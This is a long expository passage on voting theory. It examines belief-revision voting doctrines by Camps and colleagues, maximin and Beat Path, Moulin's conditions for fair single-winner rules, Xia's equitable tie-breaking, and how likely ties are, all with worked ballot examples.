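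Goodness can also reject every option, even when a majority approves of one. In the 100-voter example described earlier, 60 voters approve of a and 35 approve of b, but 75 prefer b to a. Because 65 voters consider b bad and 75 prefer b to a, the belief that a is bad rises from 40 to 65. The same preference raises the belief that b is good from 35 to 60, since 60 voters consider a good. Both options end with 60 for and 65 against, an acceptability of −5. The Swiss procedure would adopt a, while the later method of Camps and colleagues, which picks the option with the highest positive acceptability, would keep the status quo.

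The revision can also work in the other direction, as with the counts from a November 2004 referendum in the Swiss canton of Bern. Voters judged both parliament's amendment and a rival people's amendment, and said which they preferred.

| Question | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's amendment | 109,812 for | 102,796 against |
| People's amendment | 104,144 for | 106,832 against |
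| Which is better? | 101,586 parliament's | 106,863 people's |

The people's amendment lost its own vote by 2,688. But 106,863 people preferred it to parliament's amendment, which 109,812 approved, so the revised belief that the people's amendment is good is 106,863. The belief that it is bad stays at 106,832, so the goodness doctrine accepts it by 31 votes. Parliament's amendment has a higher acceptability, 109,812 − 106,832 = +2,980, and wins under both the Swiss procedure and the later method of Camps and colleagues. However, a canton that adopted every proposal with a positive acceptability would also adopt the people's amendment, which voters had rejected.

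### Can a group believe what few of its members believe?

The two Swiss results raise a doubt about applying the principle of the weakest premise to groups. The principle is reasonable enough for one person, since someone who is fairly sure that b is bad and that b is better than a ought to be fairly sure that a is bad. In a group, however, different people may support the two premises. In the 100-voter example, 65 voters consider b bad and 75 prefer it to a, but only 40 do both. Those 40 are the only voters who disapproved of a before the revision. The other 25 voters who consider b bad approve of a and prefer it to b, yet the revision counts them as support for the view that a is bad.

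The ballots already seem to contain this information, since a consistent voter who accepts both premises also accepts the conclusion and has said so on the ballot. The revised belief of 65 is therefore hard to interpret as a count of voters' opinions. Camps and colleagues describe the revision as "a quantitative virtual deliberation", which suggests that it shows where discussion would lead. But real deliberation might lead elsewhere, since the 25 voters would have no reason to give up their approval of a.

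A better defence uses the sizes of the majorities to decide which one should be overruled. The majorities hold that a is good, that b is bad, and that b is better than a. Whatever the group does will go against one of these opinions. If it adopts a, 75 voters would rather have had b. If it adopts b, 65 would rather have kept the status quo, and if it adopts neither, 60 would rather have had a. The goodness doctrine rejects both proposals and so overrules the smallest of the three majorities, just as minimax does in a cycle. This defence doesn't depend on any claim about what the voters would come to believe. But it does require giving a majority about which proposal is better the same weight as a majority about whether to adopt one. The Swiss procedure deliberately doesn't do this, which is easier to explain to the 60 voters who approved of a.

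## Requiring that exactly one option be accepted

In the fifteen-voter election, the prominence doctrine accepts both a and b, so a group with one office to fill still has to choose between them. Camps and colleagues describe two ways to get a single choice. The group can keep the doctrine as it is and pick the option with the highest acceptability, or it can add to the doctrine a requirement that exactly one option be accepted.

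### Picking the most acceptable option

Picking the option with the highest acceptability amounts to raising the margin for acceptance until the weaker options drop out. This doesn't produce a single winner in the fifteen-voter election, because a and b both have an acceptability of +1 and drop out at the same margin.

A smaller election from Camps and colleagues shows a different problem. Three voters rank the options in the order a, b, c, and two rank them in the order b, c, a. Option a is the Condorcet winner and the first choice of most voters.

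| Option | Least support for it | Least support against it | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3, over b and c | 2, for b and c | +1 |
| b | 2, over a | 0, for c | +2 |
| c | 0, over b | 3, for a | −3 |

Option b has the highest acceptability because no voter prefers c to it, just as D's weakness helped B in the 21-voter election. Option a lacks this advantage because two voters rank it last.

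With three options and complete rankings, this method is the Borda count. Here b wins with 7 points, against 6 for a and 2 for c. A supporter of Borda would be content with that result, since every voter ranks b first or second. But a group that wants to elect Condorcet winners needs another method.

One remedy is to drop the constraint that an option ranked below all the others is not prominent. Nothing then counts against any option, so an option's acceptability is its least support against any rival. Picking the option with the highest acceptability gives the maximin rule. When every voter ranks every option, this is the same as the minimax rule described earlier. It elects a in the five-voter election, with a least support of 3, and in the fifteen-voter election, with 6. But without the constraint, an option that loses to every other can win, as in the four-option example from Holliday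 and Pacuit.

### Writing the demand into the doctrine

The alternative is to keep both constraints of the prominence doctrine and add two more:

- at least one option is prominent (the existence clause);
- no two options are both prominent (the uniqueness clause).

Existence and uniqueness, combined with the original constraints, imply further constraints. If the group prefers x to every other option, x is prominent, so by uniqueness no other option is. If the group prefers every other option to x, x is not prominent, so by existence one of the others must be prominent.

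Now suppose the group prefers both x and y to every remaining option. It also prefers one of these two to the other, so that one beats every other option and is prominent. Even if we don't know which one it is, we can conclude that x or y is prominent and the remaining options are not.

The revision method normally uses such derived constraints too, and in this case Camps and colleagues could not show that the four original kinds were enough without them. They could have added only the derived ones, but they noticed that every constraint except uniqueness places the prominent option inside a group whose members are all preferred to every option outside it. The derivations produce such constraints only for groups containing one option, two options, all but one, or all of them.

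That covers every possible group when there are four options, but leaves out groups of three when there are five. Suppose that majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, that all three beat both d and e, and that d beats e. The derived constraints exclude e, which loses to every other option, but they allow d to be the prominent option because no single option or pair of options beats all the rest. Yet a, b and c all beat d, and it is hard to see why a cycle among those three should help d.

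Camps and colleagues therefore adopt a fuller doctrine they call comprehensive prominence. It applies the same constraint to sets of options of every size. If the group of voters prefers every member of a set X to every option outside X, then the prominent option belongs to X. In the five-option example, taking a, b and c as X excludes d. The existence clause is the special case in which X contains all the options, and the uniqueness clause remains a separate constraint.

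This is added to the doctrine and does not follow from asking for a single choice. Someone could accept existence and uniqueness and still deny that d must lose, but would have to explain why beating both d and e counts in favour of a pair of options and not of three.

### Counting the belief against each option

To find the belief that an option y is not prominent, we look at every set X that leaves y out. For each set, we find the smallest number of voters who prefer any one member to any one outsider. This is the weakest premise in the argument that the prominent option belongs to X. The belief against y is the largest of these numbers. If v(r, s) is the number of voters who prefer r to s, then

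belief against y = max over non-empty sets X without y of [ min over r in X and s outside X of v(r, s) ].

In the fifteen-voter election, 10 voters prefer a to b, 11 prefer b to c, and 9 prefer c to a. Each option is missing from three sets.

| Option | Sets that leave it out, with the weakest comparison for each | Belief against it |
|---|---|---|
| a | {b}: 5; {c}: 4; {b, c}: 5 | 5 |
| b | {a}: 6; {c}: 4; {a, c}: 4 | 6 |
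| c | {a}: 6; {b}: 5; {a, b}: 6 | 6 |

For example, the set {a, b} leaves out c. Six voters prefer a to c and 11 prefer b to c, so the weakest comparison is 6.

These numbers determine the belief in favour of each option x, which equals the smallest of the beliefs against the other options. By the existence clause, x is prominent if no other option is, so the belief for x is at least as large as that smallest belief. By the uniqueness clause, if x is prominent, no other option is, so the belief for x is no larger than any of the beliefs against the others.

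For a, the smallest belief against another option is 6, because the beliefs against b and c are both 6. The method therefore accepts a, with a belief of 6 for it and 5 against. For b and c, the smallest belief against another option is the 5 against a, so the method rejects both by 6 to 5. The same ballots made a and b equally acceptable under plain prominence, but this method accepts only a.

In the five-voter election, the beliefs against a, b and c are 2, 3 and 3, so the method accepts a by 3 to 2. Option b loses its advantage because of a new argument against it. Three voters prefer a to each rival, which supports the prominence of a, and this counts against b because only one option can be prominent.

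In general, the method accepts an option exactly when the belief against it is lower than the belief against every other option. It therefore always chooses a Condorcet winner when one exists. If a set leaves out the Condorcet winner, its weakest comparison can exceed half the voters only if one of its members beats the winner. No option does, so the belief against the winner is below one half. The belief against every other option is above one half, because the set containing only the Condorcet winner leaves them out.

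If there is no Condorcet winner, the method still chooses from the smallest majority-dominant set, which is the top cycle described earlier. This set provides an argument, with the support of more than half the voters, against every option outside it. No argument against a member has that much support. If the argument's set X contains an outsider, that outsider loses to the member. If X contains only members, at least one of them fails to beat a member outside X, because otherwise X would be a smaller majority-dominant set.

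Camps and colleagues also prove that if the method accepts an option, that option is the only maximin winner. When the method accepts x, the belief for x equals x's least support against any rival. The belief against x is at least as large as any other option y's least support, because the set containing only y is one of the sets that exclude x. Since the belief for x exceeds the belief against it, x's least support is greater than that of any other option.

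So any option that comprehensive prominence accepts could have been found more easily with maximin. The extra work helps only in elections where maximin returns a winner and comprehensive prominence does not.

### An election where maximin fails

The nine-voter example from the discussion of plain prominence is such an election. The ballots from Camps and colleagues are as follows.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
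|---|---|
| 2 | b, c, a, d |
| 2 | d, c, a, b |
| 1 | a, b, d, c |
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 1 | c, a, d, b |
| 1 | b, c, d, a |
| 1 | d, a, b, c |

Options a, b and c beat one another in a cycle, each by 6 votes to 3, and all three beat d by 5 to 4. Maximin elects d, the Condorcet loser, because d has 4 supporters in every comparison, while each of the others has only 3 in its worst comparison.

Under comprehensive prominence, the strongest argument against d uses the set {a, b, c}. At least 5 voters prefer each of its members to d, so the belief against d is 5. The strongest argument against each of a, b and c uses d alone, with a belief of 4. For each option, the smallest belief against any of the other three is therefore 4, which gives these results.

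| Option | Least support (maximin) | Belief for | Belief against | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| b | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| c | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| d | 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The method rejects d and leaves a, b and c undecided. This is clearly better than electing d, but the group still has no winner, even though its doctrine requires exactly one.

Camps and colleagues proved that the method's decisions always respect the doctrine. The uniqueness clause therefore ensures that when the method accepts one option, it rejects all the others, and the existence clause ensures that when it rejects all options but one, it accepts that one. As a result, the method either accepts exactly one option and rejects the rest, or accepts none and leaves at least two undecided. Both outcomes are consistent with the doctrine.

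Believing that there is one right choice is different from knowing which it is. A jury may be certain that exactly one of two suspects committed a crime and still have equally good evidence against each. Adding the clause "exactly one of them did it" lets evidence against one count in favour of the other, but it supplies no new evidence.

Other methods for combining logically connected judgements lead to the same conclusion. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2015) studies rules that select a consistent collective view as close as possible to the majority opinions. One constraint it considers is that some option must be preferred to every other. *A Note on Embedding Voting Rules into Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, 2015) imposes a similar requirement on the outcome but still requires each voter to submit a complete ranking.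 The resulting voting rule depends on the definition of closeness.

| What the method tries to keep | Resulting voting rule | Winners with the fifteen voters |
|---|---|---|
| The greatest number of majority opinions | Copeland, which elects the option with the most pairwise wins | a, b, c |
| The greatest number of individual opinions | Borda | a, b |
| The largest majorities first | Maximin | a |

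Each collective judgement that these methods return has exactly one option at the top. A method can return several judgements when they are equally close to the voters' views, as two of the three methods do in the fifteen-voter election. Endriss therefore defines a rule as returning a set of collective judgements. The constraint prevents ties within each judgement, but options can still tie by being at the top of different judgements in the set.

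### How far the method can narrow the choice

Comprehensive prominence can reject options in the top cycle, the smallest majority-dominant set. Suppose there are four copies of the nine ballots, and three of the four voters with the ranking a, b, c, d move d above c. Option d now beats c by 19 votes to 17, so the top cycle contains all four options. The method still rejects d, by 17 to 16, and leaves the others undecided.

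This happens because the argument for choosing from {a, b, c} is still the strongest. At least 17 voters prefer each member of the set to d, and no other set that excludes at least one option has as strong a worst comparison. Camps and colleagues call a set with the strongest worst comparison a maximin set, and there may be several. They prove that unless the method leaves every option undecided, all the options it does not reject belong to every maximin set. So if no option belongs to all the maximin sets, the method rejects nothing.

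*The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) gives another reason to choose from the maximin sets. A group may want, above all, a result that does not change when someone nominates several near-copies of an option. If its next priority is to keep the majorities it overrules as small as possible, it must always choose from the union of these sets. In the 36-voter example, the union is also {a, b, c}.

### Running the procedure again

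The undecided result in the nine-voter election seems reasonable because a, b and c are in identical positions. But Camps and colleagues found that the method can also stay undecided when the cycle is uneven and one of its wins is clearly the weakest.

To see this, we adapt their example to 90 voters. We take ten copies of the nine ballots, then change one ballot from a, b, c, d to a, c, b, d and two from b, c, a, d to b, a, c, d. Now a beats b by 60 to 30, b beats c by 59 to 31, and c beats a by 58 to 32. All three still beat d by 50 to 40. The weakest win in the cycle is c over a, so we would expect a to be chosen. Comprehensive prominence instead leaves a, b and c undecided, with a belief of 40 for and 40 against each.

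All of these 40s come from the comparisons with d. If the group prefers d to everything, then d is prominent, so a, b and c are not. This is the strongest argument against each of the three. The argument for a uses the same premise to conclude that b and c are not prominent. It then uses the opposite premise, that the group prefers everything to d, to conclude that d is not prominent either, which leaves a.

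No consistent person could accept both premises. The revision method allows the argument because it lets belief in a statement coexist with belief in its negation and passes each on in separate steps. Camps and colleagues therefore call the undecided result questionable. They prove that belief against an option and belief for an accepted option never depend on contradictory premises, so this problem affects neither the rejection of d nor any acceptance.

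Their refined method removes every rejected option from the ballots and applies comprehensive prominence again to the undecided ones, for as many rounds as needed. In the 90-voter election, removing d leaves a simple cycle of three options.

| Option | Belief for | Belief against | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 32 | 31 | +1 |
| b | 31 | 32 | −1 |
| c | 31 | 32 | −1 |

The refined method accepts a, but maximin would still elect d, which has 40 supporters in its worst comparison, while a has 32 in its own. An accepted option is therefore guaranteed to be the maximin winner only among the options in the last round.

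The extra rounds are easy to defend in this election, but they make the method less unified. The original procedure's conclusions all followed from one doctrine and one set of ballots. The refined method also needs the rule that a rejected option should have no further influence, which the doctrine does not require. Plain prominence has no difficulty here, because option a has the highest acceptability at +2, while b and c have −1 each and d has −10.

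In the nine-voter election, a second round changes nothing. Removing d leaves three voters with the ranking a, b, c, three with b, c, a and three with c, a, b. Each option now has a belief of 3 for it and 3 against. Since the method has rejected none of them, further rounds would repeat this calculation.

No version of the procedure that treats voters and options equally could do better with these ballots. If we rename a as b, b as c and c as a, the number of each kind of ballot stays the same, so all three options must have the same acceptability. That acceptability must be zero, because if it were positive the method would accept all three options and violate uniqueness, and if it were negative the method would reject all three and violate existence.

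Beat Path, also known as the Schulze rule, gives the same results in both elections. *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* (Goto, Nakada and Fujishige, 2026) shows that it can also work by elimination. The procedure starts with all the pairwise counts and repeatedly deletes the smallest ones. After each deletion, it keeps only the groups of options that no outside option can reach through a chain of remaining comparisons.

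In the 90-voter election, deleting the counts of 30, 31 and 32 has no effect. Deleting the 40s leaves d with no way to reach the others, so d drops out. Deleting the 58 then removes c's win over a, and only a remains. In the nine-voter election, the last three counts are all 6 and are deleted together, leaving a, b and c as joint winners. Goto and colleagues prove that the survivors are exactly the Beat Path winners, so repeated elimination can still end with several winners.

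Camps and colleagues reported in 2011 that, in their experiments with complete rankings, every Beat Path winner was also a winner under the refined method, which sometimes had more winners. They had no proof that the refined method always includes the Beat Path winners.

The two methods can choose different options when voters leave some options unranked. In one example with seven voters, one ranks a, b, c; one ranks b, c, a; two rank c, a, b; one lists only a; and two list only b. Suppose a listed option counts as preferred to an unlisted one, and a voter expresses no preference between two unlisted options. Then a beats b by 4 to 3, b beats c by 4 to 2, and c beats a by 3 to 2. The transitivity doctrine, which is the logical counterpart of Beat Path, ranks a first. Comprehensive prominence accepts b, because at least 3 voters prefer b to each rival, while only 2 prefer a to c. Camps and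 colleagues take such cases as evidence that the best method for ranking options need not be the best for choosing one.

### What the group gives up

The existence and uniqueness clauses also change what the group can decide. In the earlier example of 26 voters choosing among three proposed parks, the goodness doctrine accepts b and c, while comprehensive prominence accepts only a, the Condorcet winner by 14 to 12. That choice is defensible if the city has money for only one park, but if it has money for two, the uniqueness clause makes it reject two parks that most voters want and build one that 17 of the 26 disapprove of.

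The existence clause has the opposite drawback, because the group can no longer reject everything. In the earlier example with 100 voters and two proposals, comprehensive prominence accepts b by 75 to 25, although 65 voters consider it bad. It would accept b by the same margin even if all 100 considered both proposals terrible, since it doesn't use approvals.

A group can avoid this by including the status quo as an option. Camps and colleagues suggest reading a ballot with approvals as a ranking that places the status quo below the approved proposals and above the disapproved ones. The 100 voters then prefer b to a by 75 to 25, a to the status quo by 60 to 40, and the status quo to b by 65 to 35. The belief against the status quo is 35, and the belief against each proposal is 40. Comprehensive prominence therefore accepts the status quo by 40 to 35. The rule still accepts exactly one option,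 but the group adopts neither proposal.

The group also gives up judging each option separately. In List (2006), *Which worlds are possible?*, each member of a group judges which of several possibilities to accept. Each member, and the group as a whole, must accept at least one possibility but not all of them. List proves that no rule can always satisfy this constraint while respecting unanimous judgements, deciding each possibility only from the votes about it, and avoiding a dictator. For example, a majority threshold accepts none of the options in the fifteen-voter election if each voter accepts only their first choice.

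Comprehensive prominence avoids List's result by letting the votes about one option affect the verdict on another. This is reasonable when options compete for one place, because a reason to choose b is then a reason not to choose a. It is much harder to justify to a patient who needs an examination or a player who has earned an honour, since neither competes with anyone else.

Existence and uniqueness can be required separately. A city that must build at least one park but can afford several needs only the existence clause. A committee that can award one prize, or withhold it when the candidates are weak, needs only the uniqueness clause.

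## Whether one winner can be chosen without favouring a voter or a candidate

In the nine-voter election where a, b and c formed an even cycle, comprehensive prominence left all three undecided because they could exchange names without changing how many ballots of each kind were cast. The same symmetry prevents any rule that treats voters and options equally from always naming one winner, and it can arise with only two voters and two options.

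Suppose Ann ranks a above b, Bob ranks b above a, and a resolute rule returns a. If we swap the names a and b on both ballots, neutrality requires the rule to return b. But the swap has the same effect as Ann and Bob exchanging ballots, so anonymity requires the rule to still return a. The rule therefore cannot be both neutral and anonymous. The same argument applies if the rule returns b at first. Xia remarks that this result is so familiar, and its proof so short, that it has no name.

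The proof works for any even number of voters split equally between two options. With an odd number of voters, majority rule always produces a winner and favours no voter or option.

### Counting divisors

With more than two options, an odd number of voters no longer guarantees that an anonymous and neutral rule can always choose a single winner. The economist Hervé Moulin found the exact condition in 1983, for elections in which every voter submits a strict ranking. Such a rule exists if and only if the number of options cannot be written as a sum of divisors of the number of voters, each greater than 1. The sum may repeat a divisor or consist of just one.

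With six voters and five options, for example, no rule can always choose one winner without favouring a voter or a candidate, because 2 and 3 both divide 6 and add up to 5. The following ballots, with one voter for each ranking, cause the problem.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 2 | b, a, d, e, c |
| 3 | a, b, e, c, d |
| 4 | b, a, c, d, e |
| 5 | a, b, d, e, c |
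| 6 | b, a, e, c, d |

If we swap the names a and b and at the same time rename c as d, d as e and e as c, each ballot turns into the next one on the list, and the last turns into the first. The group still has the same six ballots, but every option has a new name, so the rule must now return a different option from the one it returned before.

To see why a clash always involves such a sum, take any profile and collect all the renamings of the options that leave the ballot counts unchanged. Say there are g of them, including the one that changes no names. Each of the others alters every strict ranking, so the submitted rankings fall into batches of g, and the same number of voters submitted each ranking in a batch. The number of voters is therefore a multiple of g. The renamings also sort the options into groups whose members can take one another's place. By a standard theorem about symmetry,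 the size of each group divides g, and so it also divides the number of voters. If the number of options is not a sum of such divisors greater than 1, some group must have only one member. No renaming in the collection moves that option, so the rule can elect it without contradiction.

In the fifteen-voter election, the blocs of 6, 5 and 4 differ in size, so a rule could select a single winner without favouring a voter or a candidate. But because 15 is divisible by 3, the same voters could have split into three equal blocs of 5. With fifteen voters and three options, therefore, no rule can select a single winner on every profile without favouring a voter or a candidate.

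### A fair winner that everyone ranks last

Two voters and three options pass Moulin's test, since 3 is not a sum of 2s. But suppose one voter ranks the options a, b, c and the other b, a, c. Swapping a and b only exchanges the two voters' ballots, so a rule that favours no voter or candidate cannot return either option. It has to return c, which both voters rank last. If the two voters rank the options at random, this happens one time in six.

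Nobody would adopt such a rule, so Moulin also considered rules that must be efficient, meaning that they never elect an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative. The condition then becomes much stricter, because every divisor of the number of voters, other than 1, must be larger than the number of options.

If a prime number p divides the number of voters and there are at least p options, the voters can all put the same p options on top, divide equally among the p rotations of their order, and rank any other options identically below. An efficient rule has to choose one of the top p. Moving their names round one place changes all of them but leaves the ballot counts as they were, so a rule that chooses one winner must favour a voter or an option. If the number of voters and the factorial of the number of options have no common factor above 1, every renaming that moves an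 option changes the ballot counts. This is because the number of renamings that preserve the counts, including the one that changes nothing, divides both numbers and so must be 1.

| Voters | Numbers of options for which a fair single winner is always possible | The same, if the rule must also be efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | odd numbers | none |
| 3 | all except multiples of 3 | 2 |
| 5 | all except multiples of 5 | 2 to 4 |
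| 6 | none | none |
| 7 | all except multiples of 7 | 2 to 6 |
| 10 | 3 | none |
| 15 | 2, 4 and 7 | 2 |

Some accounts, such as Feys's, leave out efficiency and give the stricter condition as Moulin's condition for an anonymous and neutral rule with one winner. The example with c shows that this is wrong, because the rule exists even though 2 and 3! = 6 have a common factor. Bubboloni and Gori (2018), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, state the theorem with efficiency, and so does Xia. The confusion may come from a related result by Bubboloni and Gori, who proved that the stricter condition applies even without efficiency when a group must produce a complete ranking of the options. It applies there because a ranking must place a above b or b above a, wherever it places c.

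Shortening the ballot can make a fair rule impossible. If seven voters submit full rankings of five options, a fair rule exists. If they may name just one option, they can give one vote each to a, b and c and two votes each to d and e. We can then rotate a, b and c, and swap d and e, without changing any count. Every option moves, so a fair rule cannot pick a single winner. Xia proves that when voters may rank only one or a few options, no fair rule exists for any sufficiently large electorate if there are five options, or seven or more. The 2021 Democratic primary for mayor of New York had 13 candidates and close to a million voters, who could each rank up to five candidates. With 13 candidates, 85 voters are already enough to rule out a fair rule.

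### Relaxing equal treatment on purpose

A committee can give up part of the equal treatment. Bubboloni and Gori divide the voters into groups and the options into classes. A rule must treat the members of each group alike and the options in each class alike, but it may favour one group or class over another. They prove that any anonymous and neutral rule has a tie-breaker of this kind if no whole number above 1 divides all the group sizes and the factorial of the size of the largest class. If the rule is efficient, this condition is also necessary.

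If a committee of ten has its president in one group and the other nine members in another, it can always choose a single winner, however many options there are, because 1 and 9 have no common factor. Two groups of five can do so with up to four options. With two options, for example, a majority within the first group can settle a five-to-five tie. Groups of four and six cannot always do so even with two options, because both groups may split evenly. Two groups of five have the same problem if they must also have equal power, because the relevant number is then the committee's total of ten.

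Dividing the options into classes can also help. A committee of nine cannot always choose both fairly and efficiently among four job applicants, because 9 and 4! = 24 are both multiples of 3. If two applicants are internal and two external, and the committee is willing to favour one kind over the other, the largest class has two members and the problem disappears. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the committee already had a reason to favour that kind.

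For votes between two options, *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (Dhar, Mittal and Thomas, 2026) requires only that every voter have the same influence, even if the result can change when voters exchange ballots. A rule for six voters can meet this requirement. If there is a majority, it wins. For three-to-three splits, the group agrees in advance on a list of winning trios. Six people can be divided into two trios in ten ways, and the list names one trio from each division, chosen so that every voter appears on it five times. No voter is therefore on the winning side of more splits than anyone else.

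The same method fails with four voters. They can split two against two in only three ways, so the list has six places, which four people cannot share equally. Whether some other rule does better depends on how one measures influence. The Shapley-Shubik index is the chance that a particular voter turns a side into a winning one when voters join it one at a time in random order. The Banzhaf index is the chance that a voter decides the result when all the others vote at random. Dhar and colleagues prove that a rule with equal Shapley-Shubik indices exists for every electorate of more than one voter unless its size is a power of 2, and that a rule with equal Banzhaf indices exists for every size except 2, 4 and 8.

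This is better than giving Ann the deciding ballot, but it requires a committee to accept that three votes from one trio beat three votes from another only because the first trio is on the list. The losing trio's members would have to be persuaded that being on the winning side of other ties makes up for losing this one.

### Being fair wherever the ballots allow it

These theorems concern every profile a group could face. In most profiles there is no conflict, and many ties can be broken without favouring anyone. Suppose five committee members submit the following ballots.

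| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, c |
| 1 | b, c, a |
| 1 | c, a, b |
| 1 | c, b, a |

Each option has a Borda score of 5. Each also wins one pairwise comparison 3 to 2 and loses the other 3 to 2, so Copeland and minimax also return all three. But the ballots are not symmetric, because a, b, c is the only ranking with two supporters. The committee could therefore choose the tied option that is highest on the most common ballot, which is a. This treats voters alike because the result depends only on how many of them submit each ranking. It also treats options alike, since renaming the options would change the names on the most common ballot and the name of the winner in the same way.

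Xia's most equitable refinements apply this idea to all profiles. A profile is problematic for a given rule if each option the rule returns can be moved by some renaming that leaves the ballot counts unchanged. No tie-breaker can be fair in such a profile, and a most equitable refinement is a tie-breaker that is fair in all the others. It was not obvious that one would exist, because being fair in one profile might have ruled out being fair in another.

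Xia proves that there is always a tie-breaking rule that avoids favouring any voter or option wherever this is possible. Profiles that differ only in the names of voters and options form a family, and the choice for one profile fixes the choice for the rest of its family without affecting other families. The designer can therefore take one profile from each family, choose a tied option that keeps its name under every renaming that leaves the profile unchanged, and apply the same choice, suitably renamed, to the rest of the family.

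The number of families grows far too quickly for anyone to make a list, so the method has to find a representative from the ballots themselves. For full rankings it works as follows:

1. Find the renamings that leave the ballot counts unchanged, and set aside any tied option that one of them moves. If none is left, use a backup such as an agenda order.
2. Take the most common ranking and rename the options so that it reads 1, 2, 3 and so on. If several rankings are equally common, do this for each of them and compare the resulting ballot counts in a fixed order. Keep the renaming that gives the higher count at the first place where they differ.
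3. Elect the remaining option with the lowest number.

The second step requires trying at most as many renamings as there are voters, whereas 13 candidates have more than six billion possible renamings.

Other ballots are harder. If each voter approves of exactly two options, we can draw the options as points and each ballot as a line between two of them. Finding the interchangeable options then means finding the symmetries of a network, a well-known difficult problem in computer science. *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2024) gives methods that run in quasipolynomial time for a wide range of ballots. Their running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially. The paper also proves that, for many common types of ballot, checking whether fairness is possible in a given profile is as hard as deciding whether two networks have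 the same shape.

A most equitable refinement does not necessarily elect the better option, however. The five committee members could instead elect the tied option ranked lowest on the most common ballot, which would be c, and the method would be just as anonymous and neutral. Xia's method also depends on the rule whose ties it breaks. Applied to a rule that always returns every option, it would elect c from the ballots a, b, c and b, a, c. Applied to the Borda count, which returns a and b, it must use the backup and favour somebody. I expect almost any committee would prefer the second result, although it is less fair.

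### What the ballots settle and what they leave open

Feys describes the same division between what the ballots determine and what they don't, for tie-breaking in general. He starts with a table of standings, some of them tied, and a record such as a set of ballots or match results. Two competitors belong to the same block if the competitors can be renamed so that one takes the other's place while the standings and the record stay the same. The record completely determines these blocks.

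A full ranking also needs an order of the blocks within each tie and an order of the competitors within each block. Feys proves that every tie-breaking method that keeps the members of a block next to one another consists of the blocks, which are forced, and these two kinds of order, which he calls arbitrary. The theorem does not cover methods that place an outsider between two members of a block.

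One of Feys's examples has eight voters and four options, all level in the standings. Two voters submit each of four rankings: abcd, bacd, abdc and badc. Options a and b are interchangeable, and so are c and d, so the blocks are {a, b} and {c, d}. There are two ways to order the blocks and two ways to order the members of each, which gives eight possible rankings. He writes that none of the eight is "more honestly justified than the others".

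That goes too far, because all eight voters prefer both a and b to both c and d, so the four rankings that put c and d on top contradict every ballot. The order within a block is arbitrary, since nothing in the record could support it. The order of the blocks is arbitrary only in the sense that symmetry does not determine it, and the record may contain excellent reasons for choosing one order over another. A group that wants a single winner needs something outside the ballots only to break a tie within the top block.

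Feys also presents his impossibility theorem as stronger than Moulin's, because it needs only one symmetric case and no arithmetic. But the case he uses to show that it covers voting is an election in which nobody has voted. If exactly seven people submit strict rankings of up to six options, Moulin's arithmetic shows that no symmetric case can arise.

### How quickly ties become rare

This table gives the chance of a tie between two options when the number of voters is even. Each voter is equally likely to choose either option in the middle column, and has a 55% chance of choosing option a in the last column.

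| Voters | Chance of a tie at 50% | Chance of a tie at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.6% | 23.4% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | about 1 in 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | less than 1 in 10<sup>23</sup> |

In a perfectly balanced electorate of n voters, the chance of a tie falls in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many voters make a tie only ten times rarer. The chance falls exponentially with n if one option has even a modest lead.

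Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, proves that the same pattern holds for many rules with three or more options. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance of a tie is of order 1/√n for plurality, Borda, maximin, Beat Path and the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. For some rules and numbers of voters, particular ties are impossible. A tie among k options has a chance of order 1/n<sup>(k − 1)/2</sup>, so a three-way tie has a chance of order 1/n. Alabama's 2019 code requires the sheriff to draw lots when the two highest candidates for a county office tie but does not mention three-way ties, an omission that would rarely matter in a large election under this assumption.

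Ranked Pairs and Copeland behave differently. For Ranked Pairs, Xia gives only upper and lower bounds on the probability of a tie, which is at least of order 1/√n with n voters. Under Copeland, which counts pairwise wins, the probability does not fall to zero as the number of voters grows. With three options and an odd number of voters, every majority cycle gives each option one win, so all three tie. When all rankings are equally likely, such cycles occur in almost 9% of very large elections.

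Xia's theorems also cover more realistic electorates. An adversary chooses how likely each voter is to submit each ranking, from a given set of possibilities, and the votes are then drawn at random, so voters' underlying opinions can be related in any way. The chance of a tie falls only as a power of the number of voters, n, if the adversary can balance the tied options, and exponentially otherwise. The proofs assume that the number of options is fixed, that every ranking has at least some minimum probability, and that the random part of each vote is independent of the others. *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (2025) finds the same split for a family of rules that elect committees by approval ballots. The chance of a tie is exponentially small if one committee is best on the expected votes, and of order 1/√n otherwise.

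Independence is the assumption most likely to fail when it matters. In the US presidential election of 1800, Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr tied in the electoral college because each of their party's electors had two votes and gave one to each man. The House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose Jefferson, and the country then amended its constitution.

In real ballots from the PrefLib collection, Xia found ties in 1.6% of cases under Borda, 2.6% under Copeland and 31.3% under veto, which elects the option with the fewest last places. The veto figure is high because of cases with more options than voters. If five people rank ten options, at least five options have no last places and all of them tie. Copeland produces far fewer ties on these ballots than it would on random rankings, probably because real votes seldom contain cycles.

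### Ties that the ballots can break

These rates count every tie, including those that a tie-breaker could settle fairly. The difference is large for full rankings. By a rough calculation, if 100 voters rank three options at random, about 4% of elections end in a Borda tie, but only about 0.1% end in a tie that no fair method could break. Such a tie requires each ranking to be exactly as common as the one with the two tied options swapped, so three pairs of rankings must have equal counts. With 101 voters, Borda ties are about as common, but all of them can be broken fairly because 101 is prime.

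When voters name only one candidate, an impasse can't be avoided in this way. If two candidates tie for first place, swapping their names never changes the counts, so every such tie is an impasse. This happened in Spring Lake Park's race for mayor. Even if all 2,802 people who voted for one of the two tied candidates had chosen between them by tossing a coin, the chance of a tie would have been only 1.5%. But a country that holds thousands of local elections should expect a few ties every year, as the card draw in Gila Bend also suggests.

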